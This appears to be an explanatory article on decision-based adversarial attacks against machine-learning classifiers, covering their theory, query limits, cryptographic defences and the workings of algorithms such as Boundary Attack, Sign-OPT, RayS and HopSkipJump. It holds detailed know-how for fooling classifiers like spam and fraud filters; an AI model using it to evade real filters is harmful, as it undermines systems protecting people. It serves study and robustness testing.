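# Do decision-based attacks work on every machine-learning classifier?

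## Decision-based attacks and the claim that they work on any classifier

A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer by slightly changing its input, when the attacker can see only the label the classifier returns. Researchers have aimed such attacks at spam filters and commercial image-recognition services, partly to learn how easily those systems go wrong. Because the attacks don't use the model's gradients, their inventors have often described them as working on classifiers in general, including decision trees and systems with non-differentiable parts. How far that is true depends a good deal on what "working" means.

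### Labels, scores and distances

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. People often call these scores probabilities, but Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that very often they are not. If a score changes smoothly with the input, it has a gradient, which is a list of the rates at which the score rises or falls as each coordinate of the input increases.

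The same review includes a photograph of a bagel that a neural network labels "piano" after someone changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The changed photograph is an adversarial example, an input close to the original that the classifier labels differently. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any label except "bagel". A targeted attack, which is harder, has to produce a particular label, such as "piano".

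The perturbation size measures how close two inputs are, and it is usually computed in one of two ways. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the inputs, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each of which can range from 0 to 1. Changing every number by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 3.9. Changing only one number by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 by both measures. The second change is smaller in L2 but fifty times larger in L-infinity, so a perturbation size means little unless the measure is stated.

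The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, define it through the scores. Take the highest score among all the other labels at the changed input, and subtract the score of the original label. Where the difference is positive, an untargeted attack has succeeded; where it is zero, there is the boundary. A decision-based attacker never sees the difference itself, only whether it is positive, and must find the nearest input to the original for which it is. (A decision tree's scores jump from one value to another, and the difference can skip zero altogether. For trees it is safer to forget the scores and think only of the place where the label flips.)

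### Four kinds of attack

An attacker's options depend on what they can see of the model. If they have the gradient, the attack is fairly easy. Projected gradient descent, one of the standard methods, computes how the classifier's error changes with each coordinate of the input, adds or subtracts a small constant to increase the error, pulls the result back inside the permitted distance from the original, and repeats. This is a white-box attack, since it uses the model's internals. Some white-box attacks don't use gradients. *BOSH* (2019), a paper on decision-based attacks, cites one for ensembles of decision trees that uses mixed-integer linear programming instead.

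A score-based attacker has no access to the classifier's internals but can read its scores and estimate the gradient from them. The attacker tests one coordinate slightly above its original value and then the same amount below it, and divides the difference in score by the distance between the two values. This gives one entry of the gradient for two queries, where a query is one input sent to the classifier and the answer it returns. A full gradient for the image of 150,528 numbers would take about 300,000 queries, so much of the research on these attacks has gone into estimates that need fewer queries.

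The attacker can also build a substitute for the classifier. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent inputs they had made to a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a neural network to imitate its labels. They then used that network's gradients to make adversarial examples, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% after only 800 queries each, with large changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of two models trained on similar data to make mistakes on the same inputs.

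The last type of attack uses only the target's labels and works on the target directly. It starts from an input that already has a wrong label and may look nothing like the original, then moves that input towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

Researchers disagree on whether substitute attacks count as decision-based. Li and colleagues include them, since Papernot's version needs only labels. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use the term only for direct attacks. The narrower usage is more helpful to a tester, because a failed substitute attack may only mean that the substitute was a poor copy.

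### Why a missing gradient stops some attacks

A decision tree computes its scores from a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4. Any change to the input that leaves all the test results the same leaves the scores the same too, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the splits. Rounding has the same effect on an otherwise smooth system. For example, 0.412 and 0.414 both become 0.41, so the later steps give the same result for both. One such step between the input and the scores is enough to make the gradient zero almost everywhere if the whole input passes through it, because the gradient of a chain of operations is the product of the gradients of its steps.

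A model can also be differentiable and still give an attacker no useful gradient. This is called gradient masking, and the standard example is a defence called defensive distillation. During training, the network divides its raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, but it skips this division in use. The scores are then so large that the probabilities stick at 0 and 1, and the gradient almost vanishes. Brendel and colleagues recount that this defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The defence had hardly moved the decision boundary, though, and the success rate returned to nearly 100% once attackers took the gradient from the raw scores instead.

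An attack that reads only labels avoids this problem. Brendel's team ran their Boundary Attack on distilled networks. On handwritten digits, the median squared perturbation was 0.0042, against 0.0036 for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 0.000013 against 0.0000056. They call these sizes fairly similar, which is a little generous for CIFAR-10, where the distance was about one and a half times as large. A simple gradient attack, however, failed completely on the same distilled networks.

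Attacks that use gradients can still succeed against models with masked gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on broken gradients of some kind. They used gradients to defeat six of the seven completely and one partially, mainly by running the system unchanged in the forward direction and replacing the problematic component with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. This method requires access to the model's internals and some understanding of which component is at fault, neither of which a decision-based attack needs.

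Some decision-based attacks need no gradients from the model but still rely on the decision boundary having a reasonably regular shape. The predicted label is a step function of the input, like the output of a decision tree, so a small change to the input usually leaves it unchanged. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) instead measures the distance to the boundary in a given direction, which usually changes gradually as the direction turns. Chen and colleagues go further and estimate a gradient direction from labels collected near the boundary.

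### Where the claim comes from

Early work on attacks that use only a classifier's labels did not claim that they work on every classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who can test messages against a filter and wants the smallest change that gets one through. They studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For continuous features, they proved that an attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest possible change, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For yes-or-no features where every change counts equally, they proved that an attacker can succeed with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

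*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) extended this to classifiers that divide the inputs into two sets, one of them convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. An example is an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal traffic. The paper again proved that the attacker gets close to the minimum with a reasonable number of queries, and the proof again held only because the attacker knew what general shape to expect.

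The claim that these attacks work on any classifier came with the neural-network literature. Papernot's team wrote of their substitute method that "no part of the attack limits its applicability to other ML techniques", and gave decision trees as an example. But in their tests, a basic neural-network substitute agreed with a decision tree on about 63% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for the other four kinds of model they imitated. They suspected that the tree's discontinuity caused the lower agreement.

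The usual claim comes from Brendel and colleagues, who called the Boundary Attack the first effective decision-based attack "applicable to general machine learning algorithms and complex natural datasets". They were contrasting it with work on linear and convex-inducing classifiers, which did not carry over to other models. But they tested the attack only on image classifiers: standard neural networks, distilled ones, and two commercial models from Clarifai whose workings they could not see. They argued that the attack was general because it requires very little. The earlier work on linear filters had included proofs, which the field gave up when it moved to other classifiers.

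Later work tested other models. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm that does not depend on the classifier's gradient also applies to non-differentiable classifiers, and they reported imperceptible adversarial examples for gradient-boosted trees within 30,000 queries. Chen and colleagues worded the claim most strongly, writing that "masked gradients, stochastic gradients, and non-differentiability are not barriers to our algorithm". They had some evidence, including a random forest placed behind a step that turns every pixel fully on or off, but their convergence theorem assumes twice-differentiable scores and so does not cover that forest. They also note that every decision-based attack then in existence must query the model near its boundary, so a system that restricts such queries, or answers "unknown" there, may defeat them.

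In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) make the broadest claim, writing that decision-based attacks can target "anything that can be queried often enough; in principle, even humans". In the next sentence, they concede that the attacks typically cannot cope with noisy answers, which humans certainly give.

### Three claims in one

These statements sound alike, but a tester could take any of three things from them:

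- The attack runs. The tester can send inputs, read labels and carry out every step of the algorithm without knowing what kind of model is answering.
- The attack finds an adversarial example. It ends with a wrongly labelled input that lies within the perturbation size the tester has decided to count as small.
- The attack finds a near-smallest adversarial example at an affordable cost. No other adversarial example is much closer to the original, and the search stayed within the query budget, the number of queries the tester allows for one input.

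Brendel's "applicable" mostly means that the attack can be run on a classifier. "Not barriers" implies at least that the attack will find an adversarial example. "Often enough" sets no limit on the number of queries, although keeping that number down is most of the difficulty for anyone who pays per query.

Whether an attack finds an adversarial example depends heavily on how large a perturbation is allowed. Athalye and colleagues point out that every classifier should fail when the perturbation is unlimited, and that an attack that doesn't reach 100% success under those conditions is faulty. Under a strict limit, there may be no adversarial example to find. A classifier that gives every input the same label has none at any distance, so failing to find one is not a flaw in the attack. The sensible form of the claim is that the attack finds an adversarial example if one exists within the limit.

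A tester who wants to measure a model's robustness, and not just show that it can fail, needs an adversarial example close to the smallest possible. On Clarifai's commercial models, the Boundary Attack ended with squared perturbations between 0.01 and 0.001 for most images. For a few, it got down to around 0.0000001, the level it had reached on ordinary networks, which is at least a hundred times smaller in unsquared distance. Brendel and colleagues concluded that the Clarifai models were harder to attack. The perturbation sizes alone don't show whether the models' boundaries were farther away or the attack stopped well short of them.

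Lowd and Meek gave a counterexample to this last claim in 2005. They describe a filter with yes-or-no features that accepts exactly two inputs. The attacker knows one of them, but the other requires a smaller change to the attacker's original input. Each rejected query rules out only the input just tried, so without a lucky guess, the attacker must try the possibilities one by one. With 50 features, there are more than a million billion of them. Nobody would deploy such a filter, but it shows that no algorithm can guarantee finding a near-smallest adversarial example in a practical number of queries without assuming something about the classifier.

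## What the attack needs from the classifier

A decision-based attacker receives only labels from the classifier, so nothing else about the classifier can affect the attack.

### Same labels, same attack

A decision-based attack gets the same result on any two classifiers that give the same label to every input, provided both runs use the same original input, starting point and random seed. The attack program computes its first query from these alone, so it sends both classifiers the same input and gets back the same label. It computes each later query from the earlier queries, the labels it received and its random numbers, so those queries are also the same. Both runs therefore end with the same adversarial example or with none.

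It doesn't matter how either classifier arrives at its labels. One could be a neural network and the other a lookup table. (The proof does require that the program reads only labels. A program that also timed the replies could behave differently in the two runs.)

Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large number can stop a simple gradient attack but has no effect on a decision-based one. Suppose a network gives a photograph a raw score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". It converts these to probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total, so "cat" gets 0.88. The usual measure of error then has a gradient of 0.88 − 1, or −0.12, with respect to the "cat" score, which is large enough for an attacker to use. If all the raw scores are multiplied by 100, they become 300 and 100, and the probability of "dog" drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this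 to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and a simple gradient attack can't make progress. A decision-based attack proceeds exactly as before, because multiplying by a positive number never changes which score is highest for any input.

The proof compares two classifiers and doesn't show that the attack succeeds on either. It does imply that a decision-based attack will do exactly as well as before if a defence leaves every label unchanged. A tester can therefore infer that any defence that hinders the attack has changed some labels, made them vary from one query to the next, or restricted the queries. Similarly, a decision tree may divide the inputs into regions whose shape makes it hard to attack, but a neural network with the same regions would be just as hard to attack.

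### Distilled networks

Two separately trained models rarely agree on every label, so experiments can only approximate the conditions of the proof. Defensive distillation comes fairly close, because skipping the division of the raw scores can't change a label, for the same reason that multiplying them by 100 can't. But the defended network is trained to reproduce the probabilities of a first network, so it has its own weights and a slightly different boundary.

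This is probably why Brendel and colleagues got larger perturbations on distilled networks than on ordinary ones, by about 8% in Euclidean distance on handwritten digits and about 50% on CIFAR-10. Randomness in the search may account for a little of the difference. When they attacked a single image ten times, the runs ended at two different adversarial examples, though at similar distances from the image.

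Chen and colleagues attacked a distilled digit classifier with their algorithm, HopSkipJumpAttack. With a limit of 0.3 on the L-infinity distance, the attack succeeded on 86% of images within 1,000 queries and on 99% within 50,000. This limit is generous because it lets every pixel move almost a third of the way from black to white. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, the attack did about as well as a strong white-box attack that used the gradients of the raw scores.

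They also tried a network trained on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. With the same limit of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 11% of images after 50,000 queries, and a white-box attack called the basic iterative method succeeded on 7.4%. Adversarial training presumably hindered both kinds of attack by moving the boundary away from the images, which distillation had hardly done.

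### Conditions for a useful result

An attacker can run the algorithm using only the classifier's labels, but getting a useful result depends on several other conditions. The research papers state some of these conditions as assumptions and take others for granted because those hold for photographs.

- The tester can send any input they like. Nelson and colleagues assume this in their proofs but point out that a real spammer can't submit a list of feature values. The spammer has to write an email that produces those values, which is generally difficult.
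- The tester has a starting point. For untargeted attacks on images, Brendel's team drew every pixel at random until the classifier gave a new label, and Chen's team mixed more and more noise into the original. Neither method is likely to produce a rare label, such as "fraud" from a fraud detector. A targeted attack usually starts from a real example of the target label.
- The same input gets the same label every time. Random answers break this condition, and so does a model that someone updates during the test. Nelson's team left open whether an attacker can succeed against a filter that learns from the attacker's queries.
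- The distance measures something the tester cares about. Nelson's team let the attacker give each feature its own weight, but their guarantee of a near-smallest change fails if any weight is zero. The label might then change only at some enormous value of a feature that costs nothing to alter, and the attacker could search for it indefinitely.
- Inputs that lie between two valid inputs are valid too. Attacks often try the point halfway between the original and an adversarial example. Halfway between two photographs is something like a double exposure, which an image classifier will accept. Halfway between two computer programs, there is usually nothing that runs.
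- An input with the wanted label lies close to the original, and the search can reach it. The algorithms move in small steps and can get stuck where no small step helps, even if a closer adversarial example exists elsewhere. Chen and colleagues warn that this may happen to their targeted attack, which starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

Tests on images usually meet all of these conditions except perhaps the last. Whether the search can reach a nearby adversarial example depends on the classifier, and it is possible to construct classifiers where it can't.

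### Classifiers with no adversarial example to find

Not every step of the attack can run on every classifier. If a classifier always returns the same label, an untargeted attack never finds a starting point, so the later steps never run. A targeted attack has the same problem if the classifier never returns the target label.

Other classifiers have adversarial examples, but provably none within the tester's limit. Suppose a linear spam filter multiplies one feature by 3 and another by 4, adds the results, and flags any message with a total above zero. A message with a total of 10 is at an L2 distance of 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2 from the boundary, so no attack can get it past the filter with a smaller change.

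For neural networks, researchers have methods that compute a guaranteed distance of this kind, called a certificate, for each input. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that the certificates of the time were too weak to rule out attacks altogether. Changes larger than the certified distance could still fool the classifier without being visible to a person. Within that distance an attack should fail, so if one succeeds, the tester has found an error in the certificate or in the software.

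### Adversarial examples that take too many queries

Even when an adversarial example exists within the limit, the attack can miss it if it lies in a small, isolated region.

Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates and the L2 limit is 1. Within that limit, the classifier returns the original label everywhere except inside one randomly placed ball of radius 0.25. Even a ball of radius 0.5 would fill only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume within the limit, or less than one part in 10³⁰. The radius has to be below 0.5 because a ball of that size would reach the original input wherever it was placed within the limit.

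Until a query lands in the pocket, the classifier gives the same answers as it would if there were no pocket. By the argument about identical labels, the attacker's queries up to that point can't depend on where the pocket is. Its centre can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 from the original, and a query lands in the pocket only if it is within 0.25 of that centre. Comparing the two volumes gives each query a chance of about 1 in 3¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁷, of landing in the pocket. The chance that any of a billion queries lands there is about 2 × 10⁻³⁹.

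If a large region with a different label also lies farther away, the attack will start there, stop at the edge of that region, and report a distance greater than 1. An attacker who could read the model's definition would find the pocket immediately.

Decision-based attacks don't seem to miss much in this way on ordinary image networks. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack got a median squared perturbation of 0.10 millionths, compared with 0.075 and 0.22 millionths for two strong gradient attacks. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since gradient attacks also search locally and could miss the same pockets.

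Classifiers with much simpler decision regions can also require a huge number of queries. Nelson and colleagues proved this for classifiers whose inputs with the original label form a convex set. Suppose the attacker wants an adversarial example whose L2 distance from the original input is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, and doesn't already know the smallest distance to within that factor. In the worst case, every algorithm needs at least a^((D−2)/2) queries, where D is the number of coordinates and a = (1+ε)²/((1+ε)² − 1). With 100 coordinates and a 10% tolerance, this lower bound is about 2 × 10³⁷ queries. It falls to about 1.3 million if the attacker accepts up to twice the smallest distance.

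The attacker learns very little from queries that return the original label. Because the set of inputs with that label is convex, it must contain the queried points and everything between them. But in many dimensions, even a very large number of points spread over a sphere can leave gaps where the boundary comes much closer to the centre. A classifier whose boundary comes closer in one of those gaps would give the same answers as one whose boundary doesn't, so the attacker can't tell them apart.

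The choice of distance matters a great deal. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates. The inputs within a given L1 distance of the original form a shape with only two corners per coordinate, or 200 corners for 100 coordinates. If the set of inputs with the original label is convex and contains all the corners, it contains everything inside the shape too. The attacker can therefore test a distance with 200 queries and use binary search to narrow down the smallest distance at which the label changes. The paper's guarantee of a practical search covers L1 whichever of the two sets is convex. For L2, it applies only if the set of inputs with the wanted label is convex, and even then the number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of coordinates, which is on the order of 10 billion queries for 100 coordinates.

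These are worst cases, and real classifiers can be much easier to attack. Nelson and colleagues also proved that an attacker may need at least one query per coordinate for any of the usual distances, which would be 150,528 queries for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. On images of that size, Chen and colleagues reached a median L2 distance of 0.84 with 20,000 queries. They had no guarantee that this was close to the smallest distance, and they attacked ordinary networks, which were not designed to defeat the attack.

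Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved lower bounds for a different task. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but doesn't know the training examples. After querying the trained classifier, the attacker must choose a change for every possible input. For 99% of training sets, the attacker's changes must cause at least half as many errors as the best possible attack.

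The main theorem rests on a counting argument. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can reach at most 2^q different plans. If each plan works against at most one in a million of the classifiers that training could have produced, the attacker needs about a million plans to cover 99% of them, and so at least 20 queries. The attacker needs more queries when the boundary varies more from one training set to another.

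One of Głuch and Urbanke's examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries an attack needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples near it. If the boundary is a straight line instead, two binary searches can locate it, however many training examples there were. Another example uses data on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. For a simplified model of a neural network trained on this data, the lower bound on queries is of order d, and Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the full network is no easier to attack.

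None of these figures is a lower bound for attacking a single input, because an attacker who wants to flip one label of a nearest-neighbour classifier needs to explore only the boundary near that input. The bounds matter to an attacker who wants to query a model for a while and then attack it at will without further queries, as with a substitute model.

### Adversarial examples that take too much computation

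An attacker who could read the model would easily find the isolated pocket. Garg and colleagues constructed a classifier that has adversarial examples close to its inputs, but no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can find them, even by reading the model.

The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signing a new message without the private key is infeasible. The construction starts with any classification task whose inputs are strings of bits, and a classifier for it that has adversarial examples. It extends each input with a new public key and a signature of the input made with the matching private key, which stays secret. The new classifier checks the signature and returns the old classifier's label if the signature is valid. Otherwise it returns "tampering detected".

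An attacker who changes the original part of the input needs a new signature for it and can't produce one. They also can't swap in a public key whose private key they know, because the input stores the public key in an error-correcting code, and replacing it would change more bits than the limit allows. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could try every possible signature until one passed. Since signatures are short, the result would differ from the original in only a few more bits than an adversarial example for the old classifier.

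The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- There are one-way functions, which are easy to compute, that take exponential time to invert. These make it possible to have secure signatures that are very short compared with the key.
- The perturbation size is the number of changed bits, and it stays below a fixed fraction of the length of the encoded key.
- The attacker's computation grows no faster than some polynomial in that length. The attacker can query the classifier, draw new labelled examples and see the correct label.
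- The original task and classifier are themselves efficient to compute. Otherwise, the signatures must remain secure against an attacker who has access to them.
- A changed input that gets the answer "tampering detected" counts as a failed attack.

Under these assumptions, the attacker's success rate on a random input exceeds the old classifier's ordinary error rate by at most a negligible amount, which shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. The new classifier contains no secrets, so reading its code wouldn't help the attacker.

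A second version always returns one of two labels. Each input contains many copies of a signature, which is valid for half of the inputs and invalid for the rest, and the classifier returns 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to change a 1 to a 0, which takes too many changes, or forge one valid signature to change a 0 to a 1. An efficient attacker almost never succeeds, but one with unlimited computing power succeeds on at least half of all inputs.

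Both tasks are artificial, and Garg and colleagues left open whether anything similar is possible for a natural task such as image classification. They also proved a partial converse. Suppose the classifier can be trained efficiently, the data can be generated efficiently, and the distance can be checked efficiently. If computationally limited attackers still do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, then some problems in NP are hard even on average. Proving such a gap without any assumption would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

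Some papers with similar titles are about the difficulty of defending a classifier. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one, under a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) obtains similar results from weaker assumptions, and also describes tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are too slow to run. Attacking an efficient classifier can be trivial in such cases. In one of the tasks, the first bit of the input reveals the label, and the attacker only has to overwrite that bit.

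### Classifiers that can answer "don't know"

Chen and colleagues mention an "unknown" label as a possible obstacle to the attack. How much this label helps a classifier depends on how the tester counts "unknown" answers.

Suppose that as an input moves 10 units from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog, a classifier's confidence in "cat" falls steadily from 100% to 0% and its confidence in "dog" rises from 0% to 100%. If the classifier always returns the more likely label, its answer changes after 5 units. Now suppose it returns "don't know" whenever neither label reaches 90%. The attack then has to move the input only 1 unit if "don't know" counts as a success, but 9 units if only "dog" counts.

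The algorithm runs the same way in both cases, since it uses only whether each query returns a label that counts as a success. So a band of "don't know" answers between two regions can make the smallest successful change larger, but the search can still find it. The band becomes a serious obstacle if it surrounds every nearby adversarial example. This happens in the signature construction, where almost any change to an input leads to "tampering detected", and the few adversarial examples are as isolated as the pocket in 100 dimensions.

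When Brendel and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial models, they counted an answer of "None" as a success. This may be reasonable for a service meant to recognise brands, but less so for a filter that passes doubtful cases to a human reviewer, who might well catch the attack. Some systems can't decline to answer at all. Garg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to identify a traffic sign in real time.

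Their scoring rule is a sensible choice for testers. An attack fails if the classifier rejects the changed input, but rejecting an unchanged input counts as a classifier error. Without the second part, a classifier that answered "don't know" to everything would get a perfect score.

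## How the main attack algorithms work

This section calls an input adversarial if its label counts as a success, however far the input is from the original. The algorithms bring such an input closer to the original, and they differ mainly in how they choose the next query.

A two-coordinate example shows most of the differences. The original input is (0, 0), and an input is adversarial if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The decision boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and its nearest point to the original is (0.5, 0.5), at an L2 distance of 0.707. The starting point is (0, 2).

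### Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues is a random walk. In each round, the algorithm takes a step in a random direction, with a length of δ times the current distance from the original input, and adjusts the result so that this distance stays the same. It then queries the classifier. If the new point is adversarial, the algorithm moves it straight towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance and queries again. If either point is not adversarial, the algorithm goes back to where the round began.

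Suppose the walk has reached (0, 1), with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. A sideways step to the right gives (0.199, 0.980), which is adversarial because its coordinates add up to 1.179. Moving this point inward by 10% gives (0.179, 0.882), which is still adversarial and reduces the distance from 1 to 0.9. A sideways step to the left would have given (−0.199, 0.980), which has the original label.

When sideways steps are so short that the boundary looks flat, about half of them should stay adversarial. The algorithm therefore reduces the sideways step size, δ, if far fewer than half succeed, and increases it if about half or more do. It adjusts the inward step size, ε, in a similar way, based on how often inward steps succeed. At (0.5, 0.5), no sideways step stays adversarial, because the circle around the original only touches the boundary there. The steps then shrink, and the attack has converged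 when ε approaches zero.

The method works with any yes-or-no test of success, such as whether the original label has dropped out of the classifier's top five. But it wastes information, because a rejected step also shows where the boundary lies, and the algorithm uses that only to adjust its step sizes.

### OPT and Sign-OPT

Cheng and colleagues search for the best direction instead of the best point. Their attack, known as OPT, is built on a function g(θ), the distance from the original x₀ to the nearest adversarial input in direction θ:

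g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ is adversarial

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector θ. In the example, a direction at an angle φ to the x₁ axis has g = 1/(cos φ + sin φ), which is 1 at 90°, 0.863 at 80° and 0.707 at 45°. Unlike the label, g changes gradually here, so the attack can use it to determine which way to turn.

To measure g for the first time, OPT queries evenly spaced points along the ray until the label changes, then uses binary search to locate the boundary between the last two points. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so OPT starts from the previous distance and increases or decreases it by 1% at a time until it has a point on each side of the boundary. It then runs a binary search between them.

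The attack then estimates the gradient of g. It picks a random vector u, turns the direction slightly towards it, and computes

[(g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β] · u

with β = 0.005. It averages this over 20 random vectors and moves θ the opposite way, choosing the step size by trial.

Computing each of these values of g takes a binary search. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the exact difference with its sign, which takes one query. The attack checks the label of the point in the new direction at the old distance, g(θ). If that point is adversarial, the new direction is at least as good as the old one. Otherwise, the attack treats it as worse. In the example, if the current direction is 90° and the distance is 1, the point at 80° is (0.174, 0.985), which is adversarial, and the point at 100° is (−0.174, 0.985), which is not. Either result indicates that the attack should turn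 clockwise.

Sign-OPT looks for the direction θ with the smallest g, the distance from the original input to the decision boundary along θ. For an untargeted attack, it starts with the best of 100 random directions. Before each move, it tests whether nudging θ along each of 200 random vectors increases or decreases g. It multiplies each vector by +1 if g increases and −1 if g decreases, adds up the results, and moves θ in the opposite direction to the total. It measures the actual value of g only after each move.

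The resulting estimate is poor. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the case where the q random vectors are at right angles to one another. In d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)/d. For 200 vectors and an image of 150,528 numbers, this gives a typical cosine of about 0.03, or an angle of about 88°. That cosine is still about eleven times what a single random vector gives, and the attack progresses by accumulating many small gains.

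### RayS

RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) is a method for L-infinity distance that considers only directions in which every coordinate changes by the same amount, up or down. For a flat boundary, the best L-infinity change always has this form. Only the largest coordinate change counts, so the attacker can move every other coordinate just as far, in whichever direction helps, without increasing the distance.

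This leaves 2ᵈ directions for d coordinates, still far too many to try. RayS starts with the direction that raises every coordinate, then flips signs in blocks, first across the whole image, then in each half, then in each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip only if the boundary is closer in the new direction. Flipping blocks makes sense for images because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction.

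To test a flip, RayS first makes a single query at the best distance so far, as Sign-OPT does. If that point has the original label, RayS drops the new direction. Otherwise, it finds the new and shorter distance by binary search. There is no gradient to estimate and no step size to choose. (Anyone programming RayS from the paper should know that the printed binary search has its two branches swapped. A midpoint with the original label should become the new lower end of the interval.)

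Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the basic version of RayS ends at a direction that no single sign flip can improve, though flipping two signs at once might. This guarantee is mostly theoretical for a large image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the search can't get past the stage with 8,192 blocks of about 18 numbers each, so it never tests the single-coordinate flips that the theorem covers.

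### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJumpAttack, or HopSkipJump for short, makes use of the information that the Boundary Attack throws away. Chen and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Find the boundary by binary search on the line between the current adversarial input and the original, stopping just on the adversarial side.
2. Query many random points very close to this boundary point, and estimate the normal direction from their labels.
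3. Step away from the boundary along the estimated normal, into the adversarial region.
4. Return to step 1 from the new point.

For the estimate, the algorithm draws B random vectors u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and queries the boundary point plus δ times each one. It records φ = 1 for an adversarial answer and φ = −1 otherwise, and computes

(1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

where φ̄ is the average of all the answers. Vectors that point into the adversarial region count as they are, and the others count in reverse. Their sideways parts tend to cancel out, while the parts along the normal add up. Subtracting the average corrects for the boundary point lying slightly inside the adversarial region, which makes "yes" the more common answer.

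At (0, 1) in the example, four probes to the right, left, top and bottom are enough to find the direction of the normal. The right and top probes are adversarial, so they contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1). The left and bottom probes are not, so their directions are reversed, which adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) again. The total is (2, 2), which points exactly along the normal.

The boundary search has to be very precise in high dimensions because the algorithm sets δ to the current distance divided by d. If the search ended at a point much farther than δ from the boundary, nearly all the probes would get the same answer. For L2, the binary search stops when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) of the line's length, which takes 26 halvings for an image of 150,528 numbers. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number.

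In round t, the step along the normal has a length of the current distance divided by √t. The algorithm halves it until the new point is adversarial. With exact normals, the example goes as follows:

- The first binary search moves from (0, 2) to (0, 1), at a distance of 1.
- A step of length 1 along the normal leads to (0.707, 1.707). The line back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.293, 0.707), at a distance of 0.765.
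- The next step has a length of 0.765/√2 = 0.541 and leads to (0.676, 1.090). The return leads to (0.383, 0.617), at a distance of 0.726.

The minimum is 0.707, so two rounds have removed over 90% of the excess distance. Stepping away from the boundary helps the attack get closer to the original because it changes the direction from which the attack approaches, and the next binary search makes up for the extra distance.

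For L-infinity, the algorithm moves every coordinate by the same amount, using only the signs of the estimate. It then returns by limiting how far any coordinate may differ from the original and tightening that limit by binary search. (The paper's summary of the algorithm swaps the starting points for targeted and untargeted attacks. Its section on experiments has them the right way round.)

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT take similar measurements, but Sign-OPT's probes all lie at the same distance from the original input, while HopSkipJump's lie in every direction around the boundary point. Several later attacks rely more on the shape of the boundary. Xu and colleagues describe GeoDA, which treats the boundary as locally flat, and CGBA, which looks for boundary points along a semicircle.

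### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The Boundary Attack was published without a convergence theorem. OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump each have one, but all three theorems assume some kind of smoothness, and none guarantees that the attack will find the nearest adversarial example.

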